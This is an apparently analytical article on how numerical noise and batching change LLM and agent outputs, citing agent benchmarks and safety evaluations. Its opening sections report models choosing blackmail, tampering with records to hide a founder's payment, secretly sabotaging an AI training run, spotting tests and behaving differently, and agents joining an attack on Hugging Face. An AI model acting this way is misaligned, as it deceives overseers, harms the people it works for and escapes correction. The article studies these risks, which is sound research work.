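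The rates depend heavily on the prompt, so a decision that is nearly certain in one version of a scenario may be uncertain in another. Claude Opus 4's rate was as high as 96% in the original test but 2% in the simplified one, which asked for a single response instead of a series of actions. When Hryszko added a few sentences saying that colleagues trusted the assistant, Gemini's rate fell from 41.5% to 19%.

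Newer models rarely choose blackmail in the published scenario. Anthropic reports that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has chosen blackmail in this evaluation. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found no harmful acts in 48 runs of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario across four models. It concludes that a real test needs harder and less public scenarios.

These low rates may not reflect how the models would act in a real situation. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, a report published with the model and quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model often recognized the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic doesn't trust the results to be representative. When researchers suppressed signs of this awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

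That figure appears in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which followed up the original tests with new scenarios and ran each one 20 times per model. In one scenario, a founder who has paid himself $35,000 from a company he is closing asks an agent to tidy the records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Several other models were in between, including GPT-5.5 (13 runs), Claude Opus 4.6 (8) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (6).

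GPT-5.5 also responded in opposite ways. It hid the payment in some runs, refused to send investors a misleading notice in another, and warned them without permission in another. In a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI training run in 11 of 20 attempts, openly interfered in 8 and complied in 1. A flip could matter most at mid-range rates like these.

But the copies in these tests didn't all read the same text, because another language model played the founder and the other people, and its messages varied from run to run. Some of the differences in the copies' behavior may therefore come from what they read. Twenty runs are also too few to measure the rate of harm precisely. A model that did no harm in any of them could still have a true rate as high as 16%.

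An overall rate of harm across several scenarios can make a model's decisions look uncertain even if each one is predictable. A model that always causes harm in three scenarios out of ten and never in the other seven has an overall rate of 30%, but a flip would not change any of its decisions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) provides some evidence for this pattern. It recreated 108 reported incidents and ran five models three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions that reproduced an incident.

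The researchers repeated some of these scenarios more often. Every scenario that had led to harm did so again in at least one session, and the rest stayed harmless. The harmless scenarios are more informative, because a substantial rate of harm would probably have shown up in the repeats. In the harmful scenarios, the decision could still have varied between sessions, since only one session had to be harmful for the scenario to count.

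## Do early flips grow into different actions over a long agent run?

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes some reasoning and calls a tool, a program runs the call, and the result is added to the input for the next step. A flip in a single response can affect later text only through the words the model has written, but in an agent run it can also change which files the model has read or whether a file still exists.

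### Why differences can grow or shrink

Suppose two copies of the assistant start clearing the folder with the audit log, and noise changes one word in their first line of reasoning. One copy opens each file before deleting it, finds the evidence of fraud and asks the manager what to do. The other copy only lists the file names, sees nothing unusual and deletes everything. The copies now have different information, and the second can't reconsider because the log is gone.

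The same flip could also leave the final action unchanged. The second copy might notice the name "audit_log" in the list and open the file one step later. Or the folder might be write-protected, so the deletion fails and both copies end up asking the manager. When copies have the same goal and the same few tools, and get clear feedback on what works, they can take different steps and still end up doing the same thing.

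*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) suggests comparing runs only by the properties that later steps depend on. Two versions of a program could count as equivalent if they pass the same tests and affect the same interfaces, even if their code differs. The paper also points out that a check can come too late if the run has already done something irreversible.

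A simple model shows how growth and shrinkage combine. Suppose two copies in the same situation have a chance d of separating at each step, and two separated copies have a chance r of returning to the same situation. The chance that they are separated after n steps is

d/(d + r) × (1 − (1 − d − r)^n).

The table uses d = 1% and three values of r. All of these rates are invented.

| Chance of returning, per step | Separated after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
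|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 9% | 26% | 33% |
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

If the copies can never rejoin, as after an irreversible deletion, the chance that they end up different keeps rising as the run gets longer. If they rejoin fairly easily, that chance levels off, and a run of 200 steps is no riskier than one of 50. Most studies of repeated agent runs measure how soon the runs separate, but not how often they rejoin.

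### Sixty thousand attempts to fix software

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents repeatedly on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each task is a real problem report from a software project, and automated tests check whether the agent has fixed the problem. The agents used three models, which were Qwen3-32B, a version of it fine-tuned for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral AI.

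Each model worked in two scaffolds, the researchers' own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. Ten runs per task at temperature 0 and ten at each model's usual temperature produced 60,000 trajectories, averaging about 31 tool calls each.

The runs diverged almost at once. In nano-agent at the usual temperatures, the median first divergence came at token 9 for Qwen3-32B and token 5 for DeepSWE-preview. At temperature 0, it came at tokens 32 and 56 respectively, still a tiny fraction of a full run.

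Differences in the environment can't explain most of these first divergences, because runs of the same task start from the same prompt, and by token 56 a reasoning model is usually still in its first paragraph and hasn't seen a tool result. Numerical noise is the most likely cause, since the researchers served both models themselves, on one type of GPU and with fixed settings.

The runs also diverged sooner than Cooper and colleagues' measurements would suggest. If the chance of diverging were about 0.3% per token, the earlier estimate for two GPU types, the median first divergence would be near token 230. A median between tokens 32 and 56 requires a chance of 1.2% to 2.1% per token. The opening of an agent's reasoning, like other prose, may contain more near-ties than a math solution.

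Some prompts are less sensitive. In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B answered one prompt alone and then in four different batches, with at most 256 tokens per answer. Three of the four batched answers matched the one it gave alone, and the fourth diverged at token 58.

### The Django case

In one pair of runs, a trivial difference in wording preceded opposite results. The agent had to change a class called Paginator in Django, a framework for building websites. Paginator splits a long list into pages, and the change was meant to let a program loop over those pages in the ordinary way.

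Two runs of Qwen3-32B in nano-agent at temperature 0 wrote the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then guessed the right file path and searched only that file, while the second searched the whole directory. The first run inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and it failed the task. The second looked at more of the surrounding code, found the right place and passed.

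Bjarnason and colleagues describe this as a subtle divergence that cascades into opposite outcomes. The word at token 94 clearly changed before the failure, but it's less clear that it caused the failure. Both runs found the right file, and the first run made its mistake later, after many other tokens had also changed. Qwen3-32B solved only about one task in six in this scaffold, so it could have failed after either word. Sampling many continuations from each word, as Bigelow and colleagues did for forking tokens, would show how much the word affected the chance of failure.

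Other evidence suggests that agents can struggle to recover from a narrow first search. In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find the causes of 120 real bugs in distributed systems, which run across many machines. The agents often settled early on a plausible explanation and rarely recovered if their first search had missed the relevant code.

Even a leading agent's diagnoses varied noticeably between attempts on 19% of the bugs, and on 29% of those with vague reports and no stack trace (the record of where a program failed). The benchmark doesn't test numerical noise, but the pattern fits the idea that early differences last longer when the environment gives little feedback.

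### How much does success vary at temperature 0?

Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym had the largest spread in scores of the six agents at temperature 0. It solved 22.3% of tasks on average, with single runs between 19.8% and 25.2% and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The scores varied about as much as they would if each of the 500 tasks were an independent draw with a 22.3% chance of success, which would give a standard deviation of √(0.223 × 0.777 / 500), or 1.9 points.

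The match is weaker evidence than it looks. If some tasks are easier than others, the true value should be below 1.9, because a task that an agent always solves or always fails adds nothing to the spread. Also, a standard deviation of 1.8 points measured over only ten runs is compatible with a true value from about 1.2 to 3.3.

The other five agents varied less than the independent-draw figure. The last column of the table estimates the share of tasks whose results would differ between two runs. This share and the spread of the total score both depend on p(1 − p), where p is a task's chance of success, so the share is 1,000 times the square of the total score's standard deviation, when that standard deviation is written as a fraction.

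| Agent at temperature 0 | Average score | Standard deviation, points | Standard deviation if all tasks had the same chance | Tasks with different results in two runs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% | 1.2 | 1.7 | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 22.3% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 32% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 20.4% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 10% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 19.2% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 23% |
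| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.8% | 1.6 | 2.1 | 26% |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 35.4% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 29% |

These estimates suggest that between a tenth and a third of the tasks changed result from one run to the next. Each estimate could easily be off by half, and all assume that results on different tasks vary independently.

Running the same tasks repeatedly tests this more directly. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym solved 35.4% of tasks in a single run, but about 60% in at least one of five runs. At least about a quarter of the tasks therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others. If every task had the same 35.4% chance of success, five runs would have solved 89% of them, so many tasks failed consistently.

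Greedy decoding didn't make the scores any steadier than random sampling. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 points at the usual temperatures and from 1.0 to 1.8 at temperature 0. This makes sense if runs diverge early either way, because postponing the first divergence by a few dozen tokens makes little difference to a run of thousands.

However, the study doesn't show that numerical noise caused all of these changes in success. Once an agent starts using tools, a command may time out in one run and finish in another. Mistral AI also served Devstral-2 through its own platform, where the researchers couldn't control the hardware or the batching. And a failed repair usually means that the model made a mistake rather than decided to do something else, and it isn't a harmful choice.

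### The same agent with and without batching

*LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a direct test, although its aim was to make agents faster. In its system, a small model guesses the next few actions. A large model then generates its own action for each guessed situation in parallel, and the system keeps only actions that the large model generated.

In exact arithmetic, the guesses could change the speed but not the decisions, because the large model uses greedy decoding with or without them. It handles one request at a time without guesses, and up to three or four at once with them. If adding guesses changes the action it chooses in the same situation, numerical noise is almost certainly the reason.

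The team ran two large models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B, on two benchmarks in which agents use tools. In τ²-bench, the agent uses 44 tools to resolve telephone customers' problems. In the other, part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), it carries out a series of requests by calling functions. In most runs with batching, the agent at some step chose a different tool or different arguments than it did without batching.

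The length of the reasoning helps explain this. The models reasoned for 10 to 12 seconds per step, or roughly 400 to 450 tokens at the measured speed. A ten-step task therefore includes more than 4,000 reasoning tokens in which noise could cause a flip.

Success rates hardly changed. The batched agent solved more tasks in eight of 16 comparisons, fewer in five and the same number in three. The difference was never more than three tasks, out of 40 on τ²-bench and 60 on BFCL. But gains and losses can cancel, as they did when Qwen2.5-3B's number format was changed, so these totals don't directly show how many tasks had a different result.

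The net difference was at most three tasks in all 16 comparisons, which makes it unlikely that many tasks changed result. If ten tasks had changed result in each comparison, with gains as likely as losses, the chance of net differences this small in all 16 would be about 1 in 1,000. The true chance is higher because the comparisons reuse the same tasks and aren't fully independent, but it still seems safe to say that most of the changed decisions didn't determine whether the agent succeeded.

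A few flips did more damage. Two τ²-bench tasks used up their token budget only when the requests ran together. In an early trial on ten BFCL tasks, each run twice, the agent completed 9 of 20 attempts with one guess at a time and 14 of 20 without guesses. With two guesses at a time, it completed 13, compared with 14 without. On the 60 test tasks, the batched agent did slightly better, so the poor early result may have been chance.

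*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) provides a second test with a fixed environment. Three small models, each compressed to six degrees, acted as agents using simulated weather tools that always return the same output for the same input. Ten pairs of tasks had identical prompts and tools, so greedy decoding should have produced the same trajectory for both tasks in a pair.

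Of the 180 pairs, 100 matched and 80 differed, 43 of them in the first step and 37 later. Some runs took a different route to the same tool, which a comparison of final results might not show. Others left out the required wrapper around a tool call. The program that reads the model's output rejects a call without this wrapper, so even a formatting difference can change what an agent does by preventing the tool from running.

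Prejzner considers this consistent with numerical noise but doesn't identify a more specific cause. When he reran one set of 80 trajectories, all of them came out the same, even with a different graphics driver. So the differences may depend on a prompt's position in the sequence of tasks, possibly because the software keeps calculations from the previous prompt and then groups its sums differently. The members of a pair had different scoring rules, so the test doesn't show how often the change affected success.

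### Different orders for the same patient

*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the text and actions of an agent across repeated runs in a simulated hospital. The agent reads a patient's records and can send orders, such as a referral or a prescription. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, did each of 50 tasks five times at temperature 0.05 and five times at 0.7.

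Greedy decoding was exactly reproducible on this system, which handled one request at a time, so all the variation in the main experiment came from random sampling. But sampling at temperature 0.05 is a close substitute for numerical noise, because it rarely picks the second-ranked token unless the margin is small. The software divides each logit by the temperature before computing probabilities, which makes every margin 20 times as wide. With a margin of 0.05 nats, the second-ranked token has a 27% chance. At 0.2 nats it has less than 2%, and at 0.5 nats about 1 in 20,000.

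Sampling at temperature 0.05 can therefore change only near-ties, as numerical noise does. If ρ is the density of near-ties, two runs sampled at this temperature choose different tokens at about 0.05ρ of positions. For noise between two GPU types in BF16, Cooper and colleagues' formula gives about 0.032ρ. Sampling should thus separate two runs somewhat more often than noise does, but at the same kinds of positions.

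The table counts a task if any of its five runs differed from the others. The rows about orders include only tasks in which at least one run sent an order, so the totals vary.

| What differed | Qwen3-4B at 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.05 | Qwen3-4B at 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | 28 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Orders, in any way | 3 of 20 | 11 of 21 | 10 of 20 | 43 of 43 |
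| Whether the agent sent an order | 0 of 20 | 1 of 21 | 4 of 20 | 26 of 43 |
| Address the order went to | 3 of 20 | 8 of 21 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 43 |
| Clinical content of the order | 0 of 20 | 0 of 21 | 0 of 20 | 28 of 43 |

At 0.05, the trajectories differed in more than half of the tasks, but the orders within a task never differed in medical code, value, drug or dose. Most differences did not reach the content of the order, and some that did were cosmetic. For example, one run could label a procedure "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and another could label it "Orthopedic surgery referral", with the same code.

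The address matters, though. The researchers sent the same order to two addresses the agents had used. The hospital's record server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. So a near-tie in how the model writes a web address could determine whether a patient gets a referral.

Missing feedback also let the difference persist in this case. The benchmark never sent orders to the server, but reported every readable order to the agent as successful. A real server would have returned an error, and the agent might have corrected the address.

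Whether the orders differed depended heavily on the task. At temperature 0.05, orders differed in 14 tasks across the two models, and 13 of these were referrals. In the 20 cases where the agent had to record a measurement, the orders never differed. The rate for one kind of action may therefore be a poor guide to the rate for another.

At temperature 0.7, Llama's orders changed in substance between runs. In one task, it recorded the same blood pressure under the systolic code in one run and the diastolic code in others. Sampling at this temperature can pick a different token even when one has a clear lead. Numerical noise is a much smaller disturbance, so these results are a poor guide to its effects.

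Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran a small direct test of noise, sending clinical questions under greedy decoding while other requests were in progress. In 4 of 12 combinations of model, question and seed setting, the model no longer gave the same text all 20 times. One model gave three different answers about a patient who was rapidly getting worse. The answers differed in wording and in the type of shock they suspected, but all three named the same urgent action. The test covered only single answers, not complete agent runs.

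Both models were small and heavily compressed, and they failed most of the tasks. When an agent passed a task in all five runs, its orders did not differ in substance between runs. This fits the pattern in mathematics and code, where answers were most consistent on problems a model could solve reliably.

### Do longer runs lead to more different decisions?

Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to diverge more in substance because each difference affects everything after it. This is plausible, but they didn't compare short tasks with long ones.

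Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, examined run length. Four models answered questions that require combining several facts, using separate tools to search for documents, read them and submit an answer. The documents never changed, so the environment added no variation. The main experiment used a temperature of 0.7, but Mehta also ran 20 questions five times each at temperature 0.

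| Model | Different action sequences in five runs, temperature 0 | At temperature 0.7 | Accuracy at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 3.3 | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.2 | 75% |

A value of 1.0 means that all five runs took the same actions on almost every question. So for Claude and Gemini, any differences in the text almost never changed the actions. On a typical question, Llama's runs produced at least two different sequences of actions.

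The test is small. All four models ran on outside services, so numerical noise is only one possible cause. The temperature setting on such a service may not work as expected. Gemini gave identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs at temperature 0.7 until Mehta changed a second sampling setting.

In the main experiment, questions that took more steps had more distinct action sequences, with a correlation between 0.50 and 0.74 depending on the model. Part of this is automatic, since a sequence of eight actions has more places to differ than a sequence of three. Hard questions may also cause both longer searches and more uncertainty, in which case length itself isn't the cause.

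However, a comparison across models suggests that a long run alone does not make an agent erratic. On 50 SWE-bench tasks, Claude averaged 53 steps and GPT-5 about 10, but Claude's step count varied less between runs, relative to its average (18% against 30%). Llama took fewer steps than Claude, and its step count varied the most (69%).

Different actions also often made no difference to the result. Agreement between runs on the second action barely predicted whether the most common answer was right. On 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, the runs took at most two different routes and usually reached the same wrong answer. So some mistakes are as repeatable as correct answers, even with random sampling.

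The risk of a changed action can add up over many separate decisions. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether agents discriminate, repeating a request with greedy decoding produced the same action 99.5% of the time. Each test was a single model call. If an agent made 30 decisions in a row, each with the same 0.5% chance of changing, about 14% of runs would contain at least one changed action. With 200 decisions, 63% would. These figures estimate only how often runs diverge and don't account for runs that later return to the same course.

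The evidence suggests that noise changes decisions in agent runs as well as wording. Xu and colleagues' result is the strongest support, because batching was essentially the only thing that changed. It is much less certain that the number of changed outcomes keeps rising as runs get longer. It is also unclear whether anyone has run the same agent tasks with both ordinary and batch-invariant kernels. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses tools with fixed outputs, which would suit such a comparison, but it runs the models at temperature 1.

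Harmful choices may also behave differently from the tasks in these studies. An agent that breaks a program's syntax can see the error message and try again, which pushes different runs toward the same working solution. An agent that deletes an audit log sees only that the deletion succeeded, with no sign that the choice was wrong. Copies could still return to the same act because they share a goal, much as models in the blackmail scenario tended to restate their plans. But a shared goal would make them agree on a harmful act as readily as on a harmless one.

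## How far can noise alone make many copies behave differently?

The agent studies compared a few runs at a time, but a company may run thousands of copies of one model. If they all face the same decision about an audit log, it matters both how often a copy deletes the log and whether the copies tend to delete it together.

### A thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 copies work for 1,000 companies, receive the same input, and each have a 10% chance of deleting their company's log. If they behave identically, either every log disappears or none does, and the 10% only reflects our uncertainty about which will happen. If they vary independently, we should expect about 100 of the logs to disappear.

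Each of 1,000 copies acts with probability p. If they all make the same choice, the probability that all of them act is p, and so is the probability that at least one does. If they choose independently, the probability that all of them act is p^1000, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^1000.

| Chance per copy | How the copies vary | All 1,000 act | At least one acts | Average number that act |
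|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Identically | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.1% | Independently | Practically 0% | 63% | 1 |
| 10% | Identically | 10% | 10% | 100 |
| 10% | Independently | Practically 0% | Practically 100% | 100 |
| 99.9% | Identically | 99.9% | 99.9% | 999 |
| 99.9% | Independently | 37% | Practically 100% | 999 |

The average number of deletions is the same whether the copies act independently or identically. If each of 1,000 copies has a 10% chance of deleting its log, independent copies would almost always delete between 70 and 130 logs, while identical copies would delete all 1,000 or none. Independent copies are more dangerous if one deletion is enough to cause a disaster, but identical copies are more dangerous if the disaster requires every copy to fail at once.

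If each copy has a 99.9% chance of deleting the log, independence between copies provides almost no protection. About 999 of 1,000 copies still delete it, and the chance that fewer than 995 do is below 1 in 1,000.

### Why noise gives less than independent variation

Two copies with the same input, GPU type, software and batch shape normally add their numbers in the same order, so they make the same rounding errors and choose the same tokens. Numerical noise therefore doesn't make each copy choose independently.

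Suppose the 1,000 copies are split into equal groups, where copies in the same group behave identically and the groups behave independently of each other. In the table, each copy still has a 10% chance of deleting, so the average is still 100 deletions.

| Number of groups | All 1,000 act | At least one acts | Standard deviation of the number that act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 300 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 65% | 95 |
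| 100 | Practically 0% | 99.997% | 30 |
| 1,000 | Practically 0% | Practically 100% | 9.5 |

With even ten groups, it is very unlikely that all the copies act, but the number of deletions still varies ten times as much as it would with independent copies. Real groups would also be less separate than this, because different kernels often produce the same token.

Cooper and colleagues found a clear case of shared noise on the 30 problems of AIME'24. For two of their three models, repeated runs on the same GPU type always produced the same text, but every problem produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types. The repeated runs may have matched because all 30 problems fit into one batch of 32, which could have made the batches the same in each run. Identical batches can't be the whole explanation, since the third model's text differed in about 18% of the paired runs on the same GPU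 type.

Separate launches of the same software can agree closely too. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave matching results on 385 of 388 items across independent launches, and attributes the other three to near-ties. In another of its experiments, all 11,900 items matched.

Self-tuning software can split copies into groups that round differently, even on identical hardware. An autotuner times several versions of a kernel on the local machine and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated a search on one device, the autotuner picked a different version for one of nine matrix shapes, because some versions were almost equally fast. Two copies that each ran such a search could therefore use different versions from then on.

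Copies on different GPUs can differ even when each one is deterministic. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) describes the same 1.7-billion-parameter model running on two NVIDIA GPUs with the same architecture, identical requests and a batch-invariant server. The tokens differed in about 58% of calls in the main tests. But accuracy differed by at most one percentage point in every configuration, and all nine conclusions that the researchers rechecked stayed the same. These results are aggregates, so they don't rule out changes on individual items.

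The flips also tend to repeat. In van den Bosch's test, a prompt that diverged usually did so at the same position and toward the same rival token, so noise produces only a small set of alternative texts across the copies. In Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman test, 1,000 runs produced only 80 distinct texts.

Eighty texts could still be enough for a rare harmful act to appear. If each text had an independent 10% chance of containing one, the chance that at least one text did would be 99.98%. But these texts share their first 102 tokens and probably long stretches after that. If the model made its decision within those 102 tokens, all 80 texts would contain the same decision.

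A rate of harm measured with random sampling can't replace p in the first table either, because greedy copies follow far fewer paths. If sampled copies cause harm 10% of the time, perhaps none of the 1,000 greedy copies would, or perhaps nearly all would.

### Expressing noise as a temperature

*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes measuring a service's noise as an equivalent sampling temperature. This "background temperature" is the temperature at which a noise-free model would vary as much as the service does when its temperature is set to 0.

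To estimate it for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, they sent 200 questions to the service 100 times each at temperature 0 and kept at most 32 tokens of each answer. For each question, they recorded the largest share of answers that were identical. They then ran a small open model, SmolLM3-3B, on their own stable set-up at temperatures from 0 to 1. The temperature that gave the most similar set of shares was 0.05.

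With Llama-3.2-3B as the reference model, the best match was 0.10. Messina and Scotta averaged the two estimates and repeated the procedure for three other services, using 30 questions for each.

| Model at nominal temperature 0 | Estimate from SmolLM3-3B | Estimate from Llama-3.2-3B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
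| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A different calculation, using Cooper and colleagues' measurements, gives a similar figure. By the reasoning used for the hospital agent, noise between GPU types in BF16 makes two runs differ about as often as sampling at a temperature of about 0.03, half the median shift. In FP32, the equivalent temperature is about 0.00001.

The estimates for the four services are rough, and Messina and Scotta call their experiments a pilot. The result for GPT-4.1 nano doubled when the reference model changed, because a reference with fewer near-ties needs a higher temperature to vary as much. Outside researchers also can't tell whether rounding caused all the variation on a commercial service. The 32-token limit hides later flips. Under that limit, the Feynman prompt would have had a background temperature of 0, because all 1,000 answers were identical for more than 96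 tokens.

A single temperature also gives little information about whether copies change their behavior together. Sampling normally makes a separate draw for each copy, while noise can push hundreds of copies the same way. Two services could have the same background temperature even if one's answers vary from request to request and the other switches between two versions of each answer.

### How noise compares with sampling

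Common sampling temperatures of 0.7 to 1 are at least roughly ten times the highest of these estimates. Sampling at these temperatures can also select tokens that noise can't. A token 2 nats behind the top token is 14% as likely as the top token at temperature 1, but only about 1 in 400 billion as likely at 0.075.

Sampling produced more variation than noise alone in tests that ran both conditions side by side, though by a smaller factor than the temperatures might suggest. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) reports two studies of how consistently Mistral Large, a commercial model, gave the same output for the same input. Consistency fell from 97.3% at temperature 0 to 82.8% at 1.5 in one study, and from 91.1% to 61.1% in the other. Inconsistency therefore rose to about six times its original level in the first study and four times in the second. Larsen's refusal labels showed a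 smaller increase, though errors by the judge inflated the figures for both conditions.

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found the same ordering in programs written by ChatGPT. The programs varied least at temperature 0, more at 0.5 and most at 1, but some variation remained at 0.

All of these tests used short or self-contained tasks. In Bjarnason and colleagues' long agent runs, total scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as with ordinary sampling.

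### How noise compares with different inputs

Deployed copies rarely read exactly the same text. For example, many services insert the current date into the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message). In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) measured how much the date affects Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, and compared this with the effects of several other sources of variation. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of accuracy as a share of the average.

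| What changed | Settings compared | Variation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the system prompt | Every day of 2024 | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 5 | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 8 | 0.61% |
| Number format | 3 | 0.52% |
| GPU model | 3 | 0.48% |

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that the date matters more than batch size, number format or hardware, but the differences are small. Most of the accuracy gaps they report for MMLU are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had 285 questions. If the model answered about two thirds of them correctly, the standard deviation is about one question for batch size or GPU model and one and a half for the date.

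The model also chose only one answer token per question, so the effects of noise and the date could not build up over a long text. On GSM8K, where the model writes out its reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy differed by 9.85 points between the best and worst dates. The best and worst of about 365 random results are typically six standard deviations apart, so a 9.85-point gap implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

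Yuan and colleagues tested the same model on MATH500 while changing the hardware and batch size. Adjusted to the size of this GSM8K test, which appears to have 132 questions, their result is about 1.8 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests differ in difficulty, but it suggests that once a model writes at length, a trivial change in the input and a rounding difference can have effects of similar size.

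Results were different for GPT-5.1, a commercial model. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave it three sets of multiple-choice questions twice a day for seven consecutive days, at temperature 0 with reasoning turned off. The two scores from the same day were always identical. Between days, accuracy varied by up to 4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Some answers could have changed without affecting the score, but noise is unlikely to have changed many, since the scores matched in all 21 same-day pairs.

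Unlike noise, the date is normally the same for all the copies running on a given day, so it can change the whole fleet's behavior overnight without making any two copies disagree. User files, search results and earlier conversations differ from copy to copy, and they can change much more than a date. They can turn a 7-nat preference for "keep" into a preference for "delete", which noise cannot do.

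METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unsanctioned message board took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents ran several different models on different tasks, started at different times and read one another's messages, so the split between those that joined and those that didn't can't be attributed to numerical noise.

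### Should identical inputs always give identical outputs?

Deterministic inference means that a model always gives bit-identical results for the same input. Batch-invariant kernels achieve this on a fixed set-up, and stricter methods such as Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse come close across GPU types. Users of commercial services usually can't choose deterministic inference. *GYROval* (2026) notes that hosted services don't guarantee determinism, and that Anthropic's documentation warns that results may vary at temperature 0.

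In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that determinism is the wrong goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible responses, and a single repeatable answer shows only one of them. Their main safety argument is that a deterministic test can miss rare harmful responses. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability 1%, its greedy answer will probably look safe however often the tester repeats the test. With 300 random samples, the tester has a 95% chance of seeing the harmful answer at least once.

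They also argue that determinism helps attackers, because a prompt that gets past a model's refusals once will work every time. Determinism also removes the benefit of methods that sample several lines of reasoning and take a vote. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of approving a harmful command. If they err independently, a majority approves it 2.8% of the time. If they are identical deterministic copies with identical inputs, they always agree, so the figure stays at 10%.

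*GYROval* repeats a related warning from another researcher, Miller, about tests at temperature 0. Greedy decoding can make a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly always get it right, and one with a 40% chance always get it wrong. In Miller's true-or-false example, moving from temperature 1 to 0 raises the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4.

These are good arguments for sampling, but they give little reason to keep numerical noise. Noise changes the model's choice only when the top options are nearly tied, so it is a poor way to find an answer with a 1% probability, and it does little to make the three reviewers differ. It doesn't stop a determined attacker either. A prompt that makes the model favor the attacker's output by a wide margin works on every copy with or without noise, and if a prompt works one time in ten, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance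 of at least one success.

Deterministic arithmetic also doesn't require greedy decoding. An operator can give each copy its own random seed, so the copies vary as much as the model's probabilities allow. If the operator records the seeds, anyone can repeat a run exactly. Joshi and colleagues distinguish intentional sampling from variation caused by the hardware and batching. One goal they propose is distributional reproducibility, in which the frequencies of different outputs stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches. They want the remaining variation to reflect the model's own uncertainty, and uncontrolled rounding makes that harder to achieve.

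The case for reproducible systems is mostly practical. Cooper and colleagues note that software developers need repeatable outputs to tell a real change in behavior from noise, and that firms in finance, healthcare and law must be able to replay a response for an audit. If one copy deletes a log in a reproducible system, investigators could rerun the same input and stop at the step where the decision formed. With noise, the rerun may produce different output and never reach the deletion.

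Thinking Machines Lab argues that a little more randomness can do harm even in a system that is already probabilistic, because it can hide real errors. The lab's example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks and receiving scores. One program generates the practice answers and another updates the weights, and rounding differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In one experiment, the model's scores collapsed partway through training. When the lab made the two programs agree bit for bit, training ran smoothly. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

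If a company ran 1,000 copies of a model deterministically, with the same decoding settings and seed, testing one copy on an input would reliably show what every copy does with that exact input. An undetected mistake would also occur in every copy. Noise changes this very little when the model is confident in its mistake. To get reviewers whose errors are less alike, the company would have to use random sampling, give the copies different information or use different models.
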